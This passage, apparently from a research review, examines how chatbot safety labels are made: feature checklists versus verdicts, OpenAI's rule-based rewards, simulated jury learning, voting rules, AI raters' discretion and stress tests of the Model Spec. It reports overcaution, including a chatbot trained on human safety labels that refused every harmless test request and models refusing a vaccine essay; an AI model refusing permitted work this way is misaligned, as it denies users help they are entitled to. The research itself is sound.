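Some of the gap may also come from the number of questions, since raters who answered three had three chances to report a violation. If a borderline item had a 10% chance of a "yes" on each feature, independently, it would count as a violation 27% of the time. Raters who gave verdicts also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often, but this doesn't rule the explanation out, because they ticked features only to justify a verdict. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the verdicts did not change significantly when the researchers asked about the features first.

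The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often misclassified permitted items as violations. Their training data contained more violations, especially among borderline items, so the models learned a stricter threshold. Accuracy fell by as much as it does when 20% to 40% of the labels are corrupted.

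Forum comments are the setting most like chatbot safety, and the two kinds of label differed little there. But training on verdicts still improved accuracy in that setting by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model. "Harsher" also means harsher than the raters' verdicts, which the researchers treat as the correct standard for a system meant to reproduce human judgement. A developer who thought people too forgiving could prefer the feature labels.

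The finding complicates the advice to write more precise rules, because such rules tend to turn a verdict into a checklist, and a checklist may produce stricter labels than the people who wrote it would have given. Balagopalan and colleagues add that raters assess facts in both approaches that Röttger and colleagues compared, so neither tests what happens when raters know they are deciding whether someone broke a rule.

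### Rules that a language model can check

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took prescriptive labelling further by replacing most of the human safety labels with short statements that a language model could check one at a time.

Their policy first sorts requests into three types. The chatbot should comply with some, firmly refuse others, and decline with sympathy if the user seems at risk of self-harm. For each type, rules specify which statements should be true of a good response. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

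$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a number derived from the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. There are about 20 such numbers for each type of request.

The weights come from artificial examples that the policy has already ranked. Whenever response $a$ should beat response $b$, the penalty is

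$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a))$$

and it falls to zero once $a$ is ahead by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 2 and a polite refusal a score of 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly.

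For comparison, OpenAI collected human safety labels from raters who knew the policy and had worked on similar prompts for months. They scored four responses to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. The first chatbot trained on these labels refused every harmless request in the test.

The raters hadn't disagreed about whether to refuse. Their instructions asked for varied responses but did not specify how often a harmless request should come with a refusal that raters could mark down. Only a third of the harmless requests had such an example, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem points to the same weakness, because under it a response's score depends on which alternatives the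 raters saw beside it.

In another experiment, some raters preferred replies that answered messages about self-harm with an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users outside the United States. The instructions did not cover this, so the raters relied on their own experience.

Mu and colleagues fixed the main problem by adding refusals as bad examples, and then trained the human-label chatbot reported in their results. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which chatbot had written them.

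| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The ranking depends on the combined score giving safety and usefulness equal weight. On unsafe prompts from real users, an automated check found disallowed content in 4% of responses from the rule-based chatbot and 0.2% of those from the one trained on human labels. A developer who cared mostly about harm would have chosen the human labels. The human evaluation used only about 350 prompts, and the rule-based chatbot's lead over the one trained for helpfulness alone was within the margin of error. More rounds of repair might also have improved the human labels.

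The clearest advantage was speed. The researchers could correct a faulty statement and regrade everything, but they might not discover a fault in the human labels until after training, and would then need new labels.

The chatbot trained on small factual checks refused far fewer harmless requests than the one trained on people's ratings, although Balagopalan and colleagues' result suggests it would be stricter. The likely reason is that most of the checks concern the form of a response. Judging whether a reply contains an apology leaves little room for the benefit of the doubt, unlike judging whether a dog is large.

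The harder judgement is the earlier one, deciding which type of request the user has made. An automated system did this for the rule-based chatbot, and human labels matched its decision for 85% of the requests it sorted as ones to comply with. The ruling on the painkiller question depends on this step, because a perfect answer to a request for information is a serious violation if the request was for a method of self-harm. The statements enforce one reading only after the request has been sorted, so they don't resolve ambiguity about its type.

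### An opinion to survey or a rule to apply

Whether developers should preserve or suppress disagreement depends on what they think a safety label is. Perspectivists treat it largely as an opinion. If so, a majority vote presents the largest group's views as the truth, and Basile and colleagues object that the model then passes those views on to its users as seemingly objective advice. On the opposing view, the label applies a rule that the developer has already adopted, so a rater who marks a permitted reply unsafe because it offends them has made an error.

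For the labels that train a chatbot's rulings, the case for enforcing one reading of the policy is more convincing. A chatbot has to give one ruling at a time, and users can reasonably expect the same ruling on equivalent requests. Raters' differing opinions can't provide that consistency until someone chooses a threshold, and that choice is itself a policy, often an unwritten one. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see the standard and object to it, as Röttger and colleagues point out. Their experiment is also the best evidence here that a developer can greatly reduce contradictory labels.

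Perspectivists can fairly reply that someone's opinion went into the guidelines. High agreement among trained raters can hide how unpopular a rule is, because the labels don't record the views that raters set aside. A developer who had only the third group's labels from the Twitter experiment could not tell from a kappa of 0.78 that similar people, asked for their own opinions, were deeply divided about the same posts.

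This is a strong argument for surveying people before writing the policy and again after changing it. It is a weaker argument for training on the survey. A developer who mixes the two kinds of label has the worst of both, since the labels then neither measure opinion properly nor apply a consistent rule. (Ambiguity also survives in carefully written rules, for people and AI raters alike.)

### Whether language models can predict the split

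Surveys are expensive, so a developer might ask a language model to predict how people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using data on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. They compared models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that was trained with rewards for answers a computer could verify, such as solutions to maths problems.

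Asking models for a percentage worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement across 1,000 random items from each dataset. The highest correlation for any prompted model was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot preferences. A much smaller model that they trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for preferences.

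They also tested items on which between a third and half of the raters had opposed the majority. The ordinary models' predictions were off by about 20 to 30 percentage points on average, and reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones in 82% of comparisons. These errors are large, since always answering "50%" on such items would never be off by more than 17 points. The small trained models had an average error of about 10 points on the disputed chatbot preferences, but they may have predicted something near 50% for everything, given their correlation of almost zero on the random items.

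Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority's label more than predictions of how raters split. Step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary models, so reasoning itself probably isn't the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the guidelines and treated everyone as following them in the same way, while the ordinary model's response took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. The reasoning model was in effect predicting prescriptive labels, although the task was to predict survey responses.

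These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kulmizev and colleagues, who found that the spread of AI raters' labels only partly matched human disagreement and that the mismatch differed between models. Predicted splits therefore can't yet replace people's votes. A developer who switched AI raters could get a different list of contested cases even if people's views hadn't changed.

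## Jury learning and the choice of whose judgement decides

Even if a moderator could predict perfectly that 60% of people would call a comment toxic, they would still have to decide what to do about it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that the moderator also needs to know who the 60% are. In their system, the developer chooses who should decide a case and in what proportions, for example six men and six women, and software predicts how such a jury would rule. They built it for moderating online comments, but a chatbot developer could use a similar jury to judge the packet-limit response to the painkiller question.

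### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

The training data consist of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each of the 17,280 raters scored at least 20 comments and reported their gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they had children, and whether religion was important to them. The system learns from every rating separately, as perspectivists recommend. If any score of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagree with each other 35.9% of the time.

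Nobody has rated the new comments that the system has to judge. Film recommendation services have a similar problem when they predict what a customer will think of a film, and Gordon and colleagues adapted a network designed for such services. For each prediction, it receives three lists of numbers:

- The text's list comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, and is similar for similar comments.
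- The list for the rater's groups lets the model use what it has learned from other people with the same gender, race or politics.
- The individual rater's own list captures how that person differs from others in those groups.

The network combines the lists into one predicted score for that rater and that comment.

The developer then sets the makeup of a twelve-seat jury. A seat can be reserved for raters with one trait or several, such as Black LGBTQ+ women. The software draws a random matching rater from the dataset for each seat, predicts the score each would give, and averages the twelve scores. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. A median of 1 or more means "toxic". The median limits the damage if the model is wrong about a few jurors, but not if it is wrong about most of them.

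An average isn't a majority vote. Three jurors who score a comment 4 are enough to make it "toxic" even if the other nine score it 0. (For yes-or-no labels, the system takes a majority vote within each jury instead.)

A chart also shows the developer how the 100 juries split, which distinguishes a verdict that 85% of them reached from one that 51% reached. Clicking on a juror shows that person's predicted score, background and past ratings, the model's usual error in predicting their scores, and how they compare with the rest of their group.

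Finally, the software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If group $k$ has $p_k$ seats and a predicted score of $s_k$, the search looks for a new allocation $p_k^*$ that minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

while still filling twelve seats and moving the average score, $\frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k$, across the threshold.

### Two groups and twelve seats

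Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would flag a comment, and the moderator removes it if at least seven of twelve jurors vote to flag. A jury with six from each group is expected to cast 6 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3 = 6.0 votes to flag. With nine from the first group and three from the second, the expected number is 7.2. In the table, each juror is assumed to be a random member of their group.

| Seats for each group | Expected votes to flag | One jury removes the comment | One jury ties | Median of 100 juries removes it |
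|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6.0 | 38% | 25% | under 1% |
| 7 and 5 | 6.4 | 48% | 24% | about a third of the time |
| 8 and 4 | 6.8 | 58% | 22% | about 95% |
| 9 and 3 | 7.2 | 68% | 18% | over 99.9% |

A single jury is a poor way to decide such a case. Two separately drawn juries, each with its seats split nine and three, would give opposite rulings 44% of the time, which is hardly better than the small panels of paid raters described earlier. Taking the median of 100 juries almost eliminates this randomness for the nine-three split. But it also makes the verdict far more sensitive to the jury's composition, because moving two seats is enough to take the comment from almost always staying up to almost always coming down. With a seven-five split, repeating the whole procedure could easily reverse the ruling.

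The search for the smallest change can give a misleading result here. It would pick a jury with one seat moved to the first group, because this raises the expected vote above six. But the median of 100 such juries would remove the comment only about a third of the time.

Seating a new jury for each case can add inconsistency to jury learning's rulings. The developer can largely avoid this by keeping the same twelve people, or by averaging over every eligible member of each group, so that the same text always gets the same ruling. Two wordings of the same comment can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as with any classifier.

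Gordon and colleagues also suggest juries that change with the subject. In one of their examples, six seats are fixed and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Two people who make the same remark about women, one with "#metoo" and one without, would face different juries. If the policy treats the subject as relevant but not the hashtag, any difference between the rulings would be inconsistent. A better classifier of subjects would reduce the problem, but it would still make mistakes near the boundaries between subjects.

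### What the evaluation measured

Gordon and colleagues first tested whether the system could predict individual ratings of 5,000 new comments. A standard classifier, which predicts one score for everyone, was off by an average of 0.90 points on the five-point scale, while the full system was off by 0.61. The full system also narrowed the gap in error between racial groups. The standard classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the full system.

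The system's errors in predicting individual raters partly cancel when it averages a jury. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, its predictions of the ten-person average were off by 0.27, while the standard classifier's error on merged labels was 0.41. The jury system had an advantage because it was told which ten people had rated each comment, and with so few raters, their identities affect the average considerably.

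The researchers asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to each choose twelve jurors by race, gender and politics for an imaginary platform. They analysed only 16 juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". On average, raters in the original dataset were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members.

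The system's predictions for people who fitted these juries were off by an average of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. Its final verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. In Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), Gordon calls this "a lot of different decisions" and says that those on edge cases could make a big difference to a forum.

The comparison changes the model as well as the jury, so it is unclear how much of the 13.6% comes from the choice of jury. A fairer baseline would be the same system with a jury that matched the original mix of raters. Gomez and colleagues found that two toxicity classifiers disagreed on 7% or 8% of texts when only the random seed differed. Their texts and models were different, so this is a rough guide, but some of the changed verdicts could well come from similar random variation.

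The comments whose verdicts changed were more divisive. Pairs of raters disagreed on them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This pattern would appear if the new jurors had different views, but also if small differences between two models had tipped the closest cases.

None of these figures measures consistency. The researchers did not test whether a jury gave reworded comments the same ruling. The results also do not show how much the moderators' juries would disagree with each other. If two juries each depart from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, replacing one with the other could change anywhere from none of a forum's rulings, if they depart on the same comments, to 27% of them, if they depart on entirely different ones.

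### How much a rater's group reveals

The DICES ratings showed that raters vary widely within groups. A moderator who reserves a jury seat for a conservative woman presumably expects her to judge differently from other jurors, but treating someone as typical of their group is known as the ecological fallacy.

Gordon and colleagues respond that their system models individuals. When they removed each rater's own list of numbers and kept only the groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. The standard classifier's error was 0.90, so knowing the groups accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and knowing the person accounts for the rest.

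This is a good defence of the predictions but a weaker one of the jury seats, which moderators in the study could define only by group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added group information to a model that already predicted individual raters' toxicity labels. The predictions were not significantly better than those of a control model with randomly assigned groups. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025), the language model tested in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) did not benefit from demographic information either.

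Xu and colleagues built a network with separate parts that can specialise in different groups of raters, and compared it with jury learning and other methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity ratings, which came from the same collection that Gordon and colleagues had used. Only about 40% of the raters in that test also appeared in the training data, so jury learning had no past ratings to draw on for the rest. This is less of a problem in normal use, since jurors come from the training data. The new network predicted toxicity ratings better than every other method in every demographic group.

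It did not do so on DICES-350, the dataset closest to a chatbot's safety rulings. Demographic information did little to predict people's ratings there, and a fine-tuned Llama model performed best. Its average error was 0.63 to 0.64 on a three-point scale, depending on how the researchers grouped the raters. Always predicting "safe" would give an error of about 0.72 on the ratings that Aroyo and colleagues kept, so even the best method had only a modest advantage. In PluriHarms, too, Li and colleagues found that features of the request explained more of the variation in harm scores than anything else they added to their statistical model.

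A developer who wants a jury with varied views on risky requests might do better to choose people by how they have rated past requests than by race or age. The rating history would have to include some repeated items, or the developer could mistake a rater's inconsistency for a distinct view.

### Jurors who never meet

Real jurors hear each other's arguments before they vote. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no deliberation and uses only two features of a jury, the selection of jurors and the vote.

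It isn't clear whether jury learning makes rulings less consistent. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same people together more than once to judge similar cases online, changing their pseudonyms so that they wouldn't know they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, while combining people's views without deliberation made decisions less consistent. This seems to count against jury learning, which combines predicted judgements without deliberation. But the juries were consistent partly because discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion, which is a questionable way to achieve consistency if the aim is to give dissenters a voice. Simulated jurors also vary less than people do, since a fixed model gives the same prediction for the same text every time.

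Consent is a harder problem, because someone who scored 20 comments for a small fee could have their simulated vote counted on thousands of others, including on subjects they have never rated. Gordon and colleagues describe a related privacy risk. A varied jury may require details about raters, such as their sexual orientation, that an attacker might be able to recover from the system. The researchers suggest developing technical protections and warning raters of the risk when collecting new data. A warning would let people refuse at the start, but it wouldn't let them correct a wrong prediction of their view.

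*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses predictions only to decide when real people should vote. The system is built for volunteer moderators on Reddit, who usually decide cases alone. An earlier audit the paper cites found that two moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. Venire's model predicts each moderator's decision and recommends a panel when it predicts that the team will split. The moderators then vote, and in one version of the design they can't see others' votes until they have cast their own.

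In a simulation on toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, in which crowdworkers enforced a real forum's rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to achieve this. The second test is probably closer to moderators' actual work. Any available moderator can join a panel, so the outcome of a close case may still depend on who is online. A chatbot can't wait for a panel before answering, but its developer could use one to settle contested cases before training.

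### Who chooses the jury

The most serious objection to jury learning is that it replaces a dispute about the comment with a dispute about who should be on the jury. Whoever chooses the jurors can often decide the outcome, as the example with two groups shows.

The moderators seem to have understood this. Six of the 16 expected their jury to rate more comments as toxic. Three mentioned that they gave groups more or less say based on how well they expected each group to recognize what other groups would find toxic. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary moderator who tries out different juries until the classifier's decisions make more sense to her and her community. This could be a sensible way to match a classifier to a forum, but it could also let the moderator choose twelve jurors who agree with her.

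Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could exclude a relevant group or seat racist jurors. They reply that an ordinary classifier also has a jury, the people who labeled its data, and that nobody chose it deliberately. They want developers to publish the jury's composition so that others can challenge it, much as American lawyers can challenge the removal of a juror. They also warn that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that remain the platform's responsibility.

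Publishing a jury's composition shows how much influence different raters have, which a merged dataset hides. But it doesn't settle which composition is right. Most moderators aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. These aims conflict when a comment targets only one group. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) gives priority to the targeted group, using a model that predicts whom a statement targets and how members of that group would rate it. This makes sense for an insult, but many risky requests to chatbots don't target a group. For the painkiller question, the people with most at stake might be those at risk of self-harm, or parents who need a quick answer.

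Even a jury that everyone accepts needs a rule for combining its views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes testing language models against a jury, using a formula that merges the jurors' judgements into one score. The paper warns that majority rule can override minorities, while adding up the strength of everyone's preferences can give fanatics too much influence. The averaging in jury learning can also give fanatics too much influence, since three extreme scores can outweigh nine zeros.

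### From comments to chatbot answers

Later systems use models of individual raters to select texts as well as classify them. *Cura* (2023) predicts whether a community's chosen curators would upvote a post and updates the prediction as other members vote.

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) applied a simulated jury to data from Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note gets enough support from people with differing views to appear. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes that combined existing ones, and a simulated jury of randomly chosen raters scored them.

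The model describes a rater with only two numbers, one for their general viewpoint and one for how readily they call notes helpful. Both come from past ratings, so the system needs no demographic data. De and colleagues draw each simulated juror's answer at random according to its predicted probability, which brought the juries' scores closer to the real ones. Recording each juror's most likely answer instead can exaggerate agreement in any simulated jury. If each of twelve jurors has a 55% chance of finding a note helpful, that method gives a vote of 12 to 0, though the expected number of "helpful" votes is only 6.6.

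In the final step, notes score higher if they appeal to raters who usually disagree. The developer therefore doesn't have to assign jury seats to groups, though requiring agreement across viewpoints is also a choice about whose judgement counts. People preferred the resulting notes to the best existing ones 75.2% of the time, and to summaries the language model wrote without the jury's selection 61.5% of the time. The jury and the other checks on candidates therefore seem to have helped.

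Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the idea most directly to a chatbot's rulings. Her method learns a few basic scores that all raters share and a set of weights for each rater, instead of training one reward model on everyone's labels. If a response has basic scores of 2 and −1, a rater with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives it 1.5, and a rater with weights of 0.3 and 1 gives it −0.4. Adding a juror only requires estimating new weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough. The chatbot writes several responses to a request, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.

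The voting rule can matter as much as the jury. In the earlier painkiller example with 20 jurors, eleven rank the responses full, cautious, refusal and nine rank them cautious, refusal, full. Under Borda's rule, the cautious answer wins, as before. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. This eliminates the refusal first, and the full answer then beats the cautious one by 11 to 9. If two jurors moved from the larger group to the smaller, the cautious answer would win under both rules.

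Freedman chose instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the outcome, and language models often write several similar responses. A ruling therefore wouldn't change just because the chatbot happened to write an extra version of one response. It could still change if the chatbot happened to write a cautious answer to one wording of a question but not to another, since the jury can only choose from the responses it gets.

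Her demonstration used simulated raters with the supposed moral values of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. It showed that the jury's composition and the voting rule can both substantially change which response wins, but simulated raters can't show whether the method would represent real people accurately.

All of this work describes prototypes and tests. It provides no evidence that any AI developer lets a simulated jury decide what a chatbot may answer, though a company could do so without publishing it. One of the *Supernotes* researchers works on Community Notes, a live service at X, but its published system scores notes by ratings people have actually given.

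## Ambiguity that remains when written rules and AI raters replace votes

A developer who doesn't want to choose a jury can write down principles and have a language model apply them. People with different views of harm no longer vote on the responses, which removes one source of contradictory labels. But in practice the AI rater still has to decide which principle takes priority when two favour different answers, and whether a loosely worded rule covers a borderline case. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI raters often reach different verdicts under the same rules, and that a single AI rater can give contradictory verdicts depending on how many rules it is given at once.

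### Where principles leave a choice

Suppose a chatbot's principles are to be informative and to refer people to experts. When someone asks about the painkiller, the first principle favours the reply that gives the packet limit, and the second favours the reply that sends the user to a pharmacist. The principles don't determine which reply is better, so the rater has to decide. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "alignment discretion", by analogy with judges' discretion in applying the law.

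To measure this, they compare two responses on each principle separately, asking which one, if either, follows it better. There are three possible results.

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. The rater has no latitude, because the principles have already decided.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour opposite responses. By choosing a response, the rater also chooses which principle wins.
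- Indifference: no principle favours either response. The rater can pick either one, and nothing in the list will explain the choice.

A developer can't easily remove this latitude by writing new principles. A new principle may settle some pairs of responses that the existing ones don't distinguish, but it will probably conflict with an existing principle on other pairs. Narrower principles conflict less often but cover fewer cases.

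Buyl and colleagues applied the scheme to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset of human safety judgements. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public to help write a chatbot's principles. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs, and on the rest they agreed or favoured neither response.

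When principles conflict, a rater's choices show which ones that rater prioritizes. The researchers gave each principle a weight. They fitted these weights with the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing principles instead of responses. If a rater sides with "avoid harm" in 70 of its 100 conflicts with "be helpful", the best-fitting difference between the two weights, based on that pair alone, is ln(70/30), or 0.85. Sorting the weights gives a ranking of principles for each rater. To compare two rankings, the researchers calculated the percentage of principle pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, unrelated ones about 50% and reversed ones 100%.

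The table shows how often each rater went against principles that agreed, and how far each rater's ranking differed from people's.

| Rater | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Ranking differs from people's, HH-RLHF | Ranking differs from people's, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on people's choices | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
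| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

In HH-RLHF, human raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom, as expected in data about harmlessness. No principle won every conflict. The reward models' priorities matched the human raters' fairly closely, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top.

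Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus "arbitrary", which is too harsh on the human raters, who had never seen the 21 principles. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had used their own ideas of harm. Some of the choices counted in the 28.9% will be mistakes, some will be deliberate judgements by a different standard, and some will be cases where GPT-4o misjudged what a principle favoured. GPT-4o's own rate is below 1% because the researchers compared its choices with its own reading of the principles.

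People's priorities also depend on the question they are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. The priority ranking inferred from the helpfulness labels differed from the overall-preference ranking by 25.6%, about the same difference as when GPT-4o replaced the human raters.

Llama-3, one of the small language models, went against the consensus 67% of the time on HH-RLHF. A rater choosing at random would do so half the time, which suggests that Llama-3 often misread the task. RLHF didn't bring either small model's priorities closer to people's, and the researchers conclude that passing human discretion from a reward model to a chatbot is an unsolved problem. But they measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains it to write responses. A chatbot might learn to write the kind of refusal that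 raters preferred without learning to choose it from a pair.

A ranking can also look firmer than the judgments behind it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference". The models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Buyl and colleagues also let language models choose neither response, but they excluded those cases when calculating the rankings, so the rankings don't show where a model had no clear preference.

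### Stress-testing a written specification

A set of 21 one-line principles is bound to leave a lot open. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, is much more detailed and includes worked examples. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for cases that it still fails to settle. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied MultiPref.)

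The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three language models write a user request for each pair that an assistant could not answer without trading one value against the other. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, with the user leaning towards a different value in each. In one such version, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. More than 410,000 requests remained after the researchers discarded failed attempts.

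Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible responses to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each real answer to the closest description. Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the models' scores, calculated for each of the two values, and the larger figure counts:

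$$D = \max\bigl(\text{SD of scores for value 1},\ \text{SD of scores for value 2}\bigr)$$

The researchers counted a $D$ of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 1 on a value and six score 4, $D$ is 1.5. Among the five OpenAI models, if four give the same score and the fifth differs by four points, $D$ is 1.6. A high $D$ may therefore mean that the models are evenly split or that one is an outlier.

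Next, three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Model Spec and ruled on whether the OpenAI models' answers complied. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
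|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues were most interested in the last row, because if five models answer in very different ways and all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. They report that requests with high disagreement had 5 to 13 times the usual rate of such frequent violations. The lower figure compares 5.1% with 1.1%. The upper figure comes from a finer breakdown, in which all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

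Most of the lower figure comes from a general rise in failures. At least one model failed 3.4 times as often on requests where the OpenAI models disagreed as on random requests. Among requests with at least one failure, the share on which all five models failed rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. Even a perfectly clear specification would produce many single failures when models respond very differently, since some of them would be breaking the rules. The individual cases the researchers read are better evidence that the wording is at fault.

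In some of those cases, clauses conflict directly. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. When a request could serve research or do harm, and the restrictions don't mention the specific risk, a judge can fault the model for enabling harm if it answers or for assuming bad intentions if it refuses.

Models can also agree and still break a rule. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers think this violated the Model Spec's clauses on presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion and on keeping no topic off limits. Their reading is debatable, because the spec also calls for factual accuracy. A tester who looked only for contradictory rulings would have missed this dispute.

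The Model Spec can also fail to address differences that matter to users. When someone in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested lawful ways to stay safe, while others offered no alternatives. The judges passed all of these answers.

### Three judges and one clause

The judges often disagreed with one another. On 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with o3 68% of the time and with Gemini 72%, while o3 and Gemini agreed 77% of the time. Claude flagged 48% of the answers, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, lower than the kappa for WildGuardMix's human raters when they judged whether a response was harmful, though the tasks were very different.

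One clause they read differently is "Avoid regulated advice". A user asked, for educational purposes, for a full breakdown of the algorithm a bank uses to assess loan applications. The chatbot replied that it had no access to any bank's private algorithm and gave a simplified example instead. Claude 4 Sonnet judged this acceptable because the example was educational. o3 judged that the reply amounted to financial advice and broke the clause, because it had no disclaimer and didn't suggest consulting a qualified adviser.

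The two judges read the same reply and the same clause but disagreed about whether a teaching example counts as advice and whether it needs a disclaimer. Under o3's reading, a chatbot that gave the packet limit for a painkiller without mentioning a pharmacist would probably break the clause too.

Claude was the lenient judge in this case, although it flagged more answers than the other judges overall. The researchers found that no judge was consistently strict or lenient, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by adjusting each judge's threshold. They also checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than oversights.

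The choice of judge also changes the main result. All five models failed on 9.7% of the most contested requests when an answer needed two flags to fail, and on 49.4% when one flag was enough.

### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

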